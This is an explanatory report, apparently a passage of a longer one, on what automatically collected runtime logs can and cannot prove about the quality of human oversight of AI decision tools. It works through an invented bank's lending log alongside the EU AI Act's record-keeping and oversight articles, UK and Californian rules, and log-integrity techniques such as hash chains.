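# What automatically collected runtime logs can and cannot show about the quality of human oversight of AI

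## What is a runtime log, and what makes human oversight effective?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend decisions about people, such as whom to lend to or whose scan needs a second look. The systems make mistakes, so organisations usually have a person check the recommendation before a decision is made. The systems also automatically record their operation so that people can later work out what happened. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires both the records and the human check for uses that it classes as high-risk, and some software now scores the records as evidence of compliance. People mean several different things by a human check, and what the records can show about its quality depends on which they mean.

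### A bank and its log

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". A runtime log is one that a system writes automatically while in use, recording inputs, outputs, approvals and when each occurred. Much of its value comes from this automatic recording, since a manager who writes up the week's decisions afterwards can forget things or make their department look better than it was. But a log holds only the kinds of event that its designers chose to capture. The draft European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a separate set of requirements for making that choice and continually reassessing it.

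Take a bank whose lending department uses an AI tool. The tool reads loan applications and makes 1,000 recommendations a week, each of them either to grant the loan or to refuse it. One employee, the reviewer, must confirm or override every recommendation before the bank writes to the applicant. An override is a human decision that departs from what the AI system recommended or was about to do, so here it means granting where the tool recommended refusal, or refusing where it recommended a loan. The bank is invented, and so is this entry from its log:

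| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case number | L-20417 |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Model version | 4.2 |
| Recommendation | Refuse |
| Reviewer | R-07 |
| Action | Confirmed |
| Reason code | 03 (insufficient income) |

An auditor can tell from these seven lines that version 4.2 of the tool recommended refusal, and that somebody using the account R-07 pressed "confirm" on a Wednesday morning and gave the applicant's income as the reason. The auditor cannot tell whether that person opened the payslips or was free to reject the recommendation.

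The entry also lacks the correct answer for the case, which researchers call the ground truth. Someone has to establish it independently of the AI system and its reviewer. The bank could ask a panel of experienced credit officers to decide case L-20417 from the full file without showing them the recommendation. Waiting to see who repays would help only with the loans that the bank grants, because an applicant it refuses never gets the chance to repay or default.

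### What counts as oversight

Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system, judging its outputs and being able to change or stop what it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight has to be deliberate, which means somebody must assign the job, train the person and give the role a place in the organisation. The paper also divides oversight into several layers. The bank's reviewer works in real time, on single cases. A developer oversees the system as a whole when they notice over some months that the tool has begun to refuse too many self-employed applicants, and retrain it. A compliance officer may also oversee the whole system, to check that it meets legal requirements. Logs are useful to all of them, so a log can be a tool for oversight as well as a record of it.

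Definitions differ on whether the reviewer is an overseer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone who can intervene without being a necessary link in every decision. A clerk who has to click on each case before it can proceed is "in the loop", but that alone does not make the clerk an overseer. Gaube and colleagues' framework is broader, since it describes roles and lets one person fill two of them. In that framework, the reviewer both takes part in the lending decision and acts as a check on the tool. This broader usage suits the bank better, because the bank employs a reviewer to check the tool. The narrower definition is still a useful warning that a compulsory click guarantees only that a person has a place in the process.

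*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight. The EDPS is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, but the paper offers no legal interpretation. Oversight is meaningful when a person is actively involved in a way that improves the system's decisions and can monitor the system in substance. Such oversight is more than "a merely procedural formality, or symbolic gesture". Oversight is effective when the involvement has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", above all by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness and making decisions better and more reliable.

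The definitions of "meaningful" and "effective" oversight overlap, since both include better decisions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats the two words as synonyms. The distinction is still useful, because "meaningful" mostly describes the person's part in the process, while "effective" describes the result. If a conscientious reviewer reads every file but still misses the tool's errors, the oversight is close to meaningful but not effective.

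Oversight quality is how well the overseers prevent or correct the system's errors without adding errors of their own. A reviewer who overrode all 1,000 recommendations the tool made that week would undo every mistake, but would also add an error wherever the tool had been right.

### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They identify four conditions a person needs to meet to do this reliably, and define an overseer as effective if and only if all four hold.

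**Causal power** is the power to change the outcome. How much a person needs depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking an AI tool for university admissions may only need to be able to disregard its output and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The bank's reviewer has causal power if an override changes the letter the applicant receives. The EDPS paper gives an example of why formal authority is not enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this.

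**Epistemic access** is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including the risks and which action would reduce them. The reviewer needs to see the payslips as well as the tool's assessment of them, and it would help to know whether the tool handles irregular incomes poorly.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, undermines this condition even when all the information is on the screen. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational to focus on something else. A long run without trouble may produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Improving the bank's tool could therefore make the reviewer worse at reviewing. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision has in effect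 become automated.

**Self-control** means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. At the bank, the overseer might lose self-control by the eight-hundredth application of the week. The EDPS's summary of the four conditions replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override when appropriate. This nearly repeats causal power and omits the point about attention.

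**Fitting intentions** means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer of an admissions system who deliberately marks down applicants of colour whom the system ranked highly. Ordinary incentives can also undermine oversight. Under Robodebt, the Australian government's 2016 to 2019 scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices. Many passed them on without proper review because management's targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

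The EDPS also describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some of them received recommendations from an AI system, which had one version that mitigated bias and another that did not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Record-keeping can also distort overseers' intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if they expect to have trouble explaining the override.

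According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility for the outcome, so a reviewer who lacked the power or the information to prevent a bad decision is the wrong person to blame for it. The conditions are deliberately vague about how much is enough, and effectiveness comes in degrees. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which applies the framework to software approvals, notes that Sterz and colleagues do not empirically validate it as a universal test.

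The conditions are also hard to use as evidence. If they are applied strictly to each case, they nearly guarantee success, because a reviewer who missed an error did not know enough about that case and so lacked epistemic access. But then nobody can confirm that the conditions held without first finding out whether the decision was right. An inspector can check the conditions in advance if they are treated more loosely as standing features of the job, such as authority, access to the file, working hours and incentives. They then show only that a good review was possible, not that one took place. Gaube and colleagues avoid the problem by judging effectiveness directly, by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

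### Three claims about a review

When the bank reports that a person reviews every loan recommendation, it may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | What it means at the bank | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The system recorded a review | The log holds a "confirm" or "override" for each of the 1,000 cases | The log |
| A real review was possible | The reviewer had the authority, information, time and motive to decide otherwise | Evidence about the job and the working conditions |
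| The review worked | The reviewer corrected wrong recommendations and left right ones alone | Comparison with ground truth |

A log can record a human review even if the reviewer could not have intervened. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a bare log of actions, which records what happened, when, and whether the rules permitted it, cannot show whether a human could have intervened. That depends on whether someone had the authority to intervene at the moment of decision and whether there was enough usable time to act, and the bare log records neither. The argument is logical, and Janssen has designed an experiment to test it with expert panels but has not yet reported results. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for oversight in which the reviewer lacks the practical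 capacity for independent judgment.

A reviewer who has the file, the time and the authority to review a decision may still approve it without weighing its merits, and this token review also leaves a record. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) measured the gap between documented and observed checks in medicine. It compared the notes of nine trainee emergency physicians with what observers saw and recorded during 180 patient encounters. The notes documented physical examinations of 1,429 body systems in terms that an observer could verify, and the observers confirmed 53.2% of them. For questions about symptoms the figure was 38.5%, though that count treats the stock phrase "all other systems negative" as a claim to have asked about all fourteen systems.

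The sample was small, and unsupported entries were rarer where the examination mattered most. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The physicians wrote these notes themselves, with templates filling in some of the text, whereas the bank's software records "confirmed" only when somebody presses the button. The runtime log has that advantage over the notes, but it still doesn't show whether the person examined the file.

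Good results do not prove good reviewing either. If the tool made no errors one week, a reviewer who pressed "confirm" 1,000 times without reading anything would have a perfect score. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that when most outputs pass unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be ceremonial. A high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight either, according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which calls for qualitative review of individual cases alongside the numbers.

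People often treat a record of a review as evidence that the review worked. This is partly because the log already exists and covers every case, while ground truth requires someone to decide a sample of cases again, and for refused loans it may never become available otherwise. The word "confirmed" adds to the confusion because it can mean that a person pressed a button or that a person found the recommendation correct. Expectations also contribute. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that many organisations treat the formal presence of a reviewer as evidence of meaningful control. The EDPS finds a similar assumption among people affected by the decisions, who may believe that a human operator will inevitably catch anything that goes wrong.

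This can happen in an organisation that has no intent to deceive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that an approval queue meant to keep certain decisions in human hands failed an audit by the person who built it. The European standards bodies have written separate documents for logging and human oversight. The draft on human oversight, whose German edition is DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sets requirements for the functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output, and has a section on testing for automation bias.

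## What does the law require to be logged, and what does it require of the overseer?

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and it does not mention logs. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the bank bought its lending tool from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The tool counts as high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Neither the firm nor the bank has to meet these requirements yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

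### Article 12: a system that can keep records

High-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. This is a rule about how the provider builds the product. The system must be able to record events that are relevant for:

- identifying situations in which it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
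- helping the provider to monitor it after sale, under Article 72;
- helping the deployer to monitor it in operation, under Article 26(5).

Article 12 does not list the fields a lending tool must log, and it does not expressly require the log to show who reviewed a recommendation, what that person did or why. In the bank's entry for case L-20417, the model version and the recommendation plainly serve the article's listed purposes. It is less clear whether the reviewer's account, action and reason code do. One can reasonably argue that overrides are relevant events, since a run of them on self-employed applicants would alert the provider to a fault in the tool. But a provider that logged only inputs and outputs would have an arguable defence.

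Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, reads the article more broadly. Its guide, which is not legally binding, recommends that an organisation start from its inventory of risks and decide, for each protective measure, whether an event needs to be recorded as evidence (AESIA, 2025). The organisation then decides the record's purpose, scope and fields, and who is responsible for it. In one of the guide's examples, an AI tool for deciding which employees to promote, the record includes the user who took each action, the assessors' scores and comments, and the decision with its justification. A written justification would give an auditor much more information than the bank's "03 (insufficient income)".

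AESIA also discusses records for human oversight, using the example of an AI system that delivers insulin to diabetic patients. The records are meant to reveal anything that could endanger the patient, so that people can interrupt the system and inform the provider. These records give the overseer information, but judging how well the overseer responded would take other evidence.

### How long the logs last

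Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

Six months is a short time to keep logs of a lending decision. A customer who receives a loan in January may not miss a payment until the following year. By then the bank could have deleted the record of what the tool recommended and what the reviewer did. The system's purpose therefore suggests keeping logs for longer than six months, though the Act doesn't say how much longer. Financial institutions under EU governance rules must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, so for many banks that law will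 matter more than the six-month minimum.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. This requirement doesn't cover logs, so an investigator who arrives in the third year might find a full description of how oversight was supposed to work but no log of what happened.

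If a competent authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must give it access to any surviving logs under the provider's control. The provider may control none if the tool runs on the bank's own servers. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate with the authorities. Where relevant, the provider's instructions must explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

The July 2026 amendment gives the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, wider powers over the systems it supervises directly. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and systems inside very large online platforms. During an inspection, officials may ask staff to explain facts or documents and may record the answers. An inspector can therefore ask a reviewer how they reached a decision, which a log of button presses does not show.

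### Article 14: a person who can intervene

Article 14 first requires the provider to design the system, including its user interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

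The people assigned to oversight must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. The left column of the table summarizes the legal text, and the right column applies it to the bank.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean at the bank |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation for anomalies | The reviewer knows that the tool handles irregular incomes poorly and notices a sudden rise in refusals |
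| Remain aware of automation bias | The reviewer knows how easy it is to accept a recommendation without opening the file |
| Interpret the output correctly | The reviewer knows what a risk score does and does not mean |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The reviewer can grant a loan that the tool recommended refusing |
| Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop | The reviewer can halt the tool and pass the cases to credit officers |

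All five are capacities. The Act does not require the reviewer to override a certain number of recommendations, spend a minimum time on each, or catch a stated share of the errors, which leaves open what "effectively" means. The text better supports judging effectiveness by whether oversight works in practice. Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risk, and it would be odd to call a system effectively overseeable if trained people with all five features regularly missed its mistakes. A provider could still argue that it has complied once the features and the instructions exist.

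The provision on automation bias requires only that the provider enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency, and somebody can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. A warning on the bank's screen might make the reviewer more aware without changing how quickly they press "confirm". The paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses this requirement to show why traditional compliance testing struggles with effective oversight. A person's awareness may fade during a shift, so it is harder to test than a stop button, which an inspector can press to see if it works. The problem extends beyond Europe, since the paper lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among countries that already enforce similar but less specific requirements for human involvement.

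### What the bank owes its reviewer

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The software firm can supply an override button, but only the bank can make sure nobody reprimands the reviewer for using it. By that standard, the Polish employment service would have been at fault when its managers forbade advisers to override the algorithm, however good the software was.

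The Act does not explain "support". It would naturally include enough time to read the files, but no provision caps how many recommendations a reviewer handles in a week. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

The Act is fairly explicit about two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed, causal power and epistemic access. It contains much less about the other two, self-control and fitting intentions. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) mentions fatigue, targets or incentives, though a broad reading of "support" might include them. An organisation with targets like Robodebt's could point to trained staff with formal authority and claim to have met most of the Act's requirements for overseers.

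Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report this to the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions meet the monitoring requirement by following the governance rules in financial services law. Article 26(2) has no such provision, so the bank cannot rely on its general governance procedures to show that the reviewer is competent.

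The 2026 amendment softened Article 4, on "AI literacy". The article now requires providers and deployers only to support the development of their staff's knowledge, and states that they need not guarantee any specific level. Overseers of high-risk systems still need the competence and training that Article 26(2) requires.

### The exception for remote biometric identification

The Act links the log directly to the overseer for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people, generally at a distance and without their active participation, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

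Article 12(3) then sets a minimum content for the log:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

An auditor can use the names to establish whether two people took part, look up their training and ask them what they did. The minimum log does not have to include each person's verdict, how long each spent, or whether the second person had already seen the first one's answer, although the law requires separate verification. It covers input data only for matches, so an auditor with only this log could search for false matches but would have no images for finding people the system had missed.

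The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The logging requirements in Article 12(3) have no such exemption. When police search recorded material for a suspect, Article 26(10) also requires them to document each use of the system in the relevant police file. It forbids them from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

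### Monitoring after sale, and testing before it

Article 72 of the Act links records to oversight indirectly. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. It must use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with Chapter III, Section 2, which includes Article 14. The provider therefore has to keep checking both that people can still oversee the system effectively and that the system is still accurate.

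The bank's record of overrides would be an obvious source for this, but the software firm may not have access to it. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". The two companies could easily disagree about what the bank must hand over, so a contract that settles this in advance would help both.

Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test a system before it goes on the market to ensure that it complies with the same Section 2. They must define metrics and probabilistic thresholds beforehand. A provider that applied this literally to Article 14 might test whether reviewers catch a set share of the tool's wrong recommendations. Article 9 does not specify such a test, and one could read its thresholds as applying only to the system's own performance. But the duty to test covers all of Section 2, so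 a provider that offers only logging features as proof of effective oversight has a weak case.

### What changed in July 2026

The dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The reasons it gives are that standards and guidance were late and that member states were slow to set up the responsible authorities.

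| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where existing product law can limit the Act's requirements |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 start to apply to Annex III uses, such as lending |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |
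| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use or on sale |

The postponement does not cover Article 72, which is in a different chapter. Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it will have little practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

The wording of the main articles did not change. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists all the amendments, and none are to Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which marks amended passages in the consolidated text, marks none in that article. In Article 72, only the third paragraph changed. The Commission can no longer impose a harmonised template for the monitoring plan and must instead publish guidance with a template, which the regulation's preamble describes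 as voluntary.

Although the amendments leave the articles themselves unchanged, they do affect which systems the articles will cover. If the software firm lawfully sells the first copy of its lending tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to the tool unless its design changes significantly after that date. Later copies of the same type and model are also exempt. A provider could therefore keep selling an old model indefinitely without meeting Article 12 or Article 14, but might lose the exemption if it often retrains and redesigns the model, depending on what counts as a significant change. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

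For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including those on logging and oversight, where product law already gives equivalent protection. Machinery has moved almost entirely out of the Act, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate EU machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Standards and guidelines

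Technical standards could settle much of what the Act leaves open, such as which events a lending tool should log. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standards for logging and oversight were still drafts in the most recent listings.

In December 2025, AESIA still listed a single draft standard, prEN 18229-1, for logging, transparency and human oversight. The version that CEN-CENELEC sent to its members for comment at the enquiry stage in May 2026 covers only logging. CEN-CENELEC has a separate draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which the German catalogue lists as a September 2026 edition. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), says this draft is meant primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It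 therefore suits the provider's duties under Article 14, but may help less with the bank's duty to support its reviewer, which depends on staffing and management.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is also in preparation. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page, which lists it as a final draft, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. Smith (2026, *Two standards, one architecture*) reported in June that it had just reached the final draft stage and that neither it nor prEN 18229-1 was finished.

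To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that the delayed AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well, a measure they describe as exceptional and temporary. In that case, they will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of each standard, so a flaw raised during the enquiry, such as a missing log field, could remain in the first published edition.

The Commission also has to write guidelines. Under the July amendment, these must now cover the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well as Articles 8 to 15. The amendment set no deadline, although its preamble calls for support measures to be in place "in due time". Separate guidelines on how the Act fits together with product law are due by 1 August 2027.

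### The British and Californian tests

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection statute. The article defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must offer safeguards, including information about the decision and ways to contest it and obtain human intervention.

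The British test applies to the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act mostly applies to the system and what it enables people to do. Even if the bank's tool had every feature that Article 14 requires, a British regulator could still treat the refusal in case L-20417 as solely automated if the person using account R-07 pressed "confirm" without considering the case.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found in 2026 that some employers using automated recruitment tools wrongly believed that their managers made the decisions, when candidates with low scores were being rejected because of those scores. A manager who chooses among the remaining candidates is genuinely involved in deciding whom to hire, but not in rejecting the people the tool has already screened out. The same would happen at the bank if the tool refused the weakest applications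 and sent only the rest to the reviewer. An auditor who sampled only reviewed cases would miss these refusals, so the auditor also has to compare the number of human reviews with the total number of applicants.

The ICO advises organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. Such a log shows that reviewers sometimes disagree with the tool, and the reasons may reveal a recurring fault. But if only overrides need a reason, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, which is the deterrent Sterz and colleagues warned about. The bank's reviewers must enter a reason code for both actions, which removes the imbalance. However, picking code 03 from a menu takes about a second, so it proves little about what the reviewer considered.

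California has a more specific definition. The state's privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology, and businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For involvement to count, the reviewer must:

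- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The AI Act also refers to knowledge and authority, but the Californian requirement to analyse the output and other relevant information goes further, because it concerns what the reviewer must do in the case at hand. If the bank's reviewer could read the payslips but did not, the bank might satisfy Article 14 and still fail the Californian definition. A business whose reviewers meet the whole definition falls outside the Californian rules, including the duties to notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out. This gives businesses a reason to improve their reviews, but also to overstate how thorough weak reviews are.

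## Which facts about a review can a log establish?

A log like the bank's is usually the best evidence of who acted, when, in what order and on which version of the tool. It is much weaker evidence of whether the reviewer read the file carefully or could have decided differently.

### Accounts, times and versions

The log identifies only an account, R-07, so the auditor has to assume that its owner was using it. The staff rota can support that assumption. Logged times are only as reliable as the clocks that record them. If the lending tool and the letter system run on servers whose clocks differ by three seconds, an auditor comparing the two logs might wrongly conclude that a letter went out before anybody confirmed the decision. Numbering events in sequence avoids this problem within a single system.

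The order of events is often more informative than the exact times. If the log also records when the reviewer opens an applicant's file, the auditor can list every case in which the reviewer confirmed a recommendation before opening the file, or without ever opening it. If somebody later finds a fault in version 4.2 of the model, the bank can use the logged version numbers to find every applicant whom that version assessed.

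A log can also show whether a stop command took effect, provided it records the right events. Suppose the reviewer presses the stop button at 15:10:00 and the software records "stop command received". This entry shows only that the command arrived, so the auditor also needs the tool's later output. If its last recommendation came at 15:10:01 and the next one only after an authorised restart the following morning, the tool probably stopped. The auditor should also check the letter system, because the log would look the same if the tool had kept working but stopped logging.

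### What a hash chain protects

All of these conclusions assume that nobody changed the log afterwards. Software can make changes detectable by using a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

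*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If someone changes "Confirmed" to "Overridden" in entry 417, the stored fingerprint no longer matches the entry. Replacing that fingerprint breaks the link to entry 418, so they would also have to replace every later fingerprint in the log.

Anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint from entry 417 onwards, and the new hash chain will be consistent. They can also cut off the last fifty entries without breaking a link. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum that points readers to an open-source logging tool, is therefore a little optimistic in describing hash chains as a simple way to make tampering evident without a trusted third party. The bank can guard against both kinds of tampering by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every night.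 A digital signature adds evidence of origin, because only someone with the secret key could have produced it for that exact text.

Hash chains and signatures cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the tool fails to log three recommendations during a network fault, the entries for the other 997 still form an unbroken chain. To test whether the log is complete, the auditor needs an independent count, such as the number of decision letters the bank sent that week.

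These techniques also do not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a colleague used account R-07 while its owner was at lunch, the log names the wrong reviewer, and the hash chain preserves the mistake. Janssen therefore distinguishes a record's integrity from its answerability, which is whether anyone can use the record to establish the fact in question.

### Janssen's criterion

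Janssen starts with a yes-or-no question about specific events. A record is enough to answer the question if some procedure can derive the correct answer from it in every case the question covers, which means the answer must be a function of the record's content. If two situations could leave identical records but have different correct answers, no auditor, however skilled, can use the record to tell them apart.

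Janssen then considers legal questions that ask whether one kind of event stood in a particular relation to another. To answer such a question, the record must contain two things, either explicitly or in an equivalent form:

- **A typing**, which classifies the recorded events in the law's own categories, such as "protected data" or "external recipient".
- **The relation** on which the answer depends, such as where a piece of information came from, or whether someone's authority was still valid when they used it.

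Janssen's example is a financial firm with two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. One may read confidential papers about a deal, and the other may send messages to the trading desk. Each action is permitted, so a log that lists only the actions shows nothing wrong. The firm has broken its information barrier only if something from the papers ended up in a message. To establish that, an investigator needs a record that classifies the papers as confidential and the desk as a forbidden recipient, and that also traces the message back to the papers. The classifications alone don't show whether any information reached the desk, and the trace alone doesn't show whether the law protected the information that did.

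The argument is close to a truism, since a record that lacks a fact cannot establish it. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if the logs in use already include the typing and the relations. But the criterion is still useful to anyone designing a log, who can list the questions an investigator might ask and check what each answer depends on. It also implies that collecting more entries of the same kind will help less and less with the remaining questions.

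The planned experiment would test whether the gap matters in practice. Three panels of practitioners in fields such as data protection and audit would judge the same cases. One panel would get only an action log, another would get the log and a map of where information came from, and the third would get a record with both typing and relations. Panellists could answer "cannot determine", so that the researchers could distinguish unanswerable questions from bad guesses. If the panel with only the log did as well on questions about relations as the panel with the full record, Janssen would treat the criterion as false or trivial. Recruitment was still pending in the July 2026 version of the report.

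Janssen's criterion covers only findings about particular events and excludes properties of many decisions taken together, such as fairness and robustness. The share of a tool's errors that a reviewer catches is also such a property, so a log could meet the criterion in every individual case and still leave the quality of the oversight unknown.

### Was a human able to intervene?

The seven log lines for case L-20417 cannot establish whether a human was able to intervene, which is one of Janssen's four worked questions. Suppose that on the morning of 14 October the reviewer could grant loans of up to €20,000 and the bank sent its letters at noon. Now suppose instead that a manager had suspended the reviewer's power to override, and the system sent each refusal two seconds after the recommendation appeared. If the reviewer pressed "confirm" at 10:42:07, the seven lines would be identical in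 both cases, although a human could have intervened only in the first.

The bank could make the question answerable by recording a few more facts:

| Added field | Invented entry | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | R-07 may grant or refuse loans up to €20,000; valid from 1 September, not withdrawn | The account had the power to decide otherwise |
| Recommendation displayed | 10:40:55 | The start of the time available |
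| Letter released | 12:00:00 | The end of the time available |
| Event class | Human decision on a high-risk system's output | A link between the click and the legal question |

An auditor can now calculate that the reviewer had 79 minutes and 5 seconds to intervene, and check that the authority was valid throughout. The bank can keep permissions in a separate database, as long as that database preserves them as they stood in October and not only as they stand today.

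Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, makes a similar point on the Futurium forum, using the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can often show that the override happened, but less often what the clinician saw or whether intervention was possible. Phiri promotes a framework for recording such details, which is a reason for some caution. Royce Priem, replying in the thread, argues that both facts exist only at the moment of decision and are lost unless something captures them. This is slightly too strong, because a hospital that had kept the old software and its inputs could reconstruct the screen, but capturing the facts at the time is easier and more convincing.

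Even the fuller record might mislead. Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, because a record with the right structure can still be incomplete, selective or falsely classified. A permissions database at the Polish employment service would have listed advisers as authorised to override the algorithm, even in offices where managers had forbidden them to do so. The reviewer may also have had to divide the 79 minutes among many cases. If there were 400 to finish before noon, each would get about 12 seconds.

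### Recording hand-overs as well as outputs

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes six things to log about the work that people and AI systems do together. According to the paper, current logs mostly record system events such as inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. The paper calls the missing information the "interaction-trace gap". The left column of the table lists the six items, and the right column suggests what each might mean at the bank.

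| What the schema records | Possible entry at the bank |
|---|---|
| Transitions of authority | At 11:00 the reviewer passes a case to a senior credit officer |
| The system's declared and observed role | The tool officially advises, but some letters leave before anyone confirms them |
| Oversight checkpoints | The points at which a person had to look at the case before it could proceed |
| Repair episodes | The reviewer notices a misread payslip and has the tool run again |
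| Grounding signals | The reviewer and the tool are working from the same version of the file |
| Ownership of the final decision | The credit officer, rather than the reviewer, decides |

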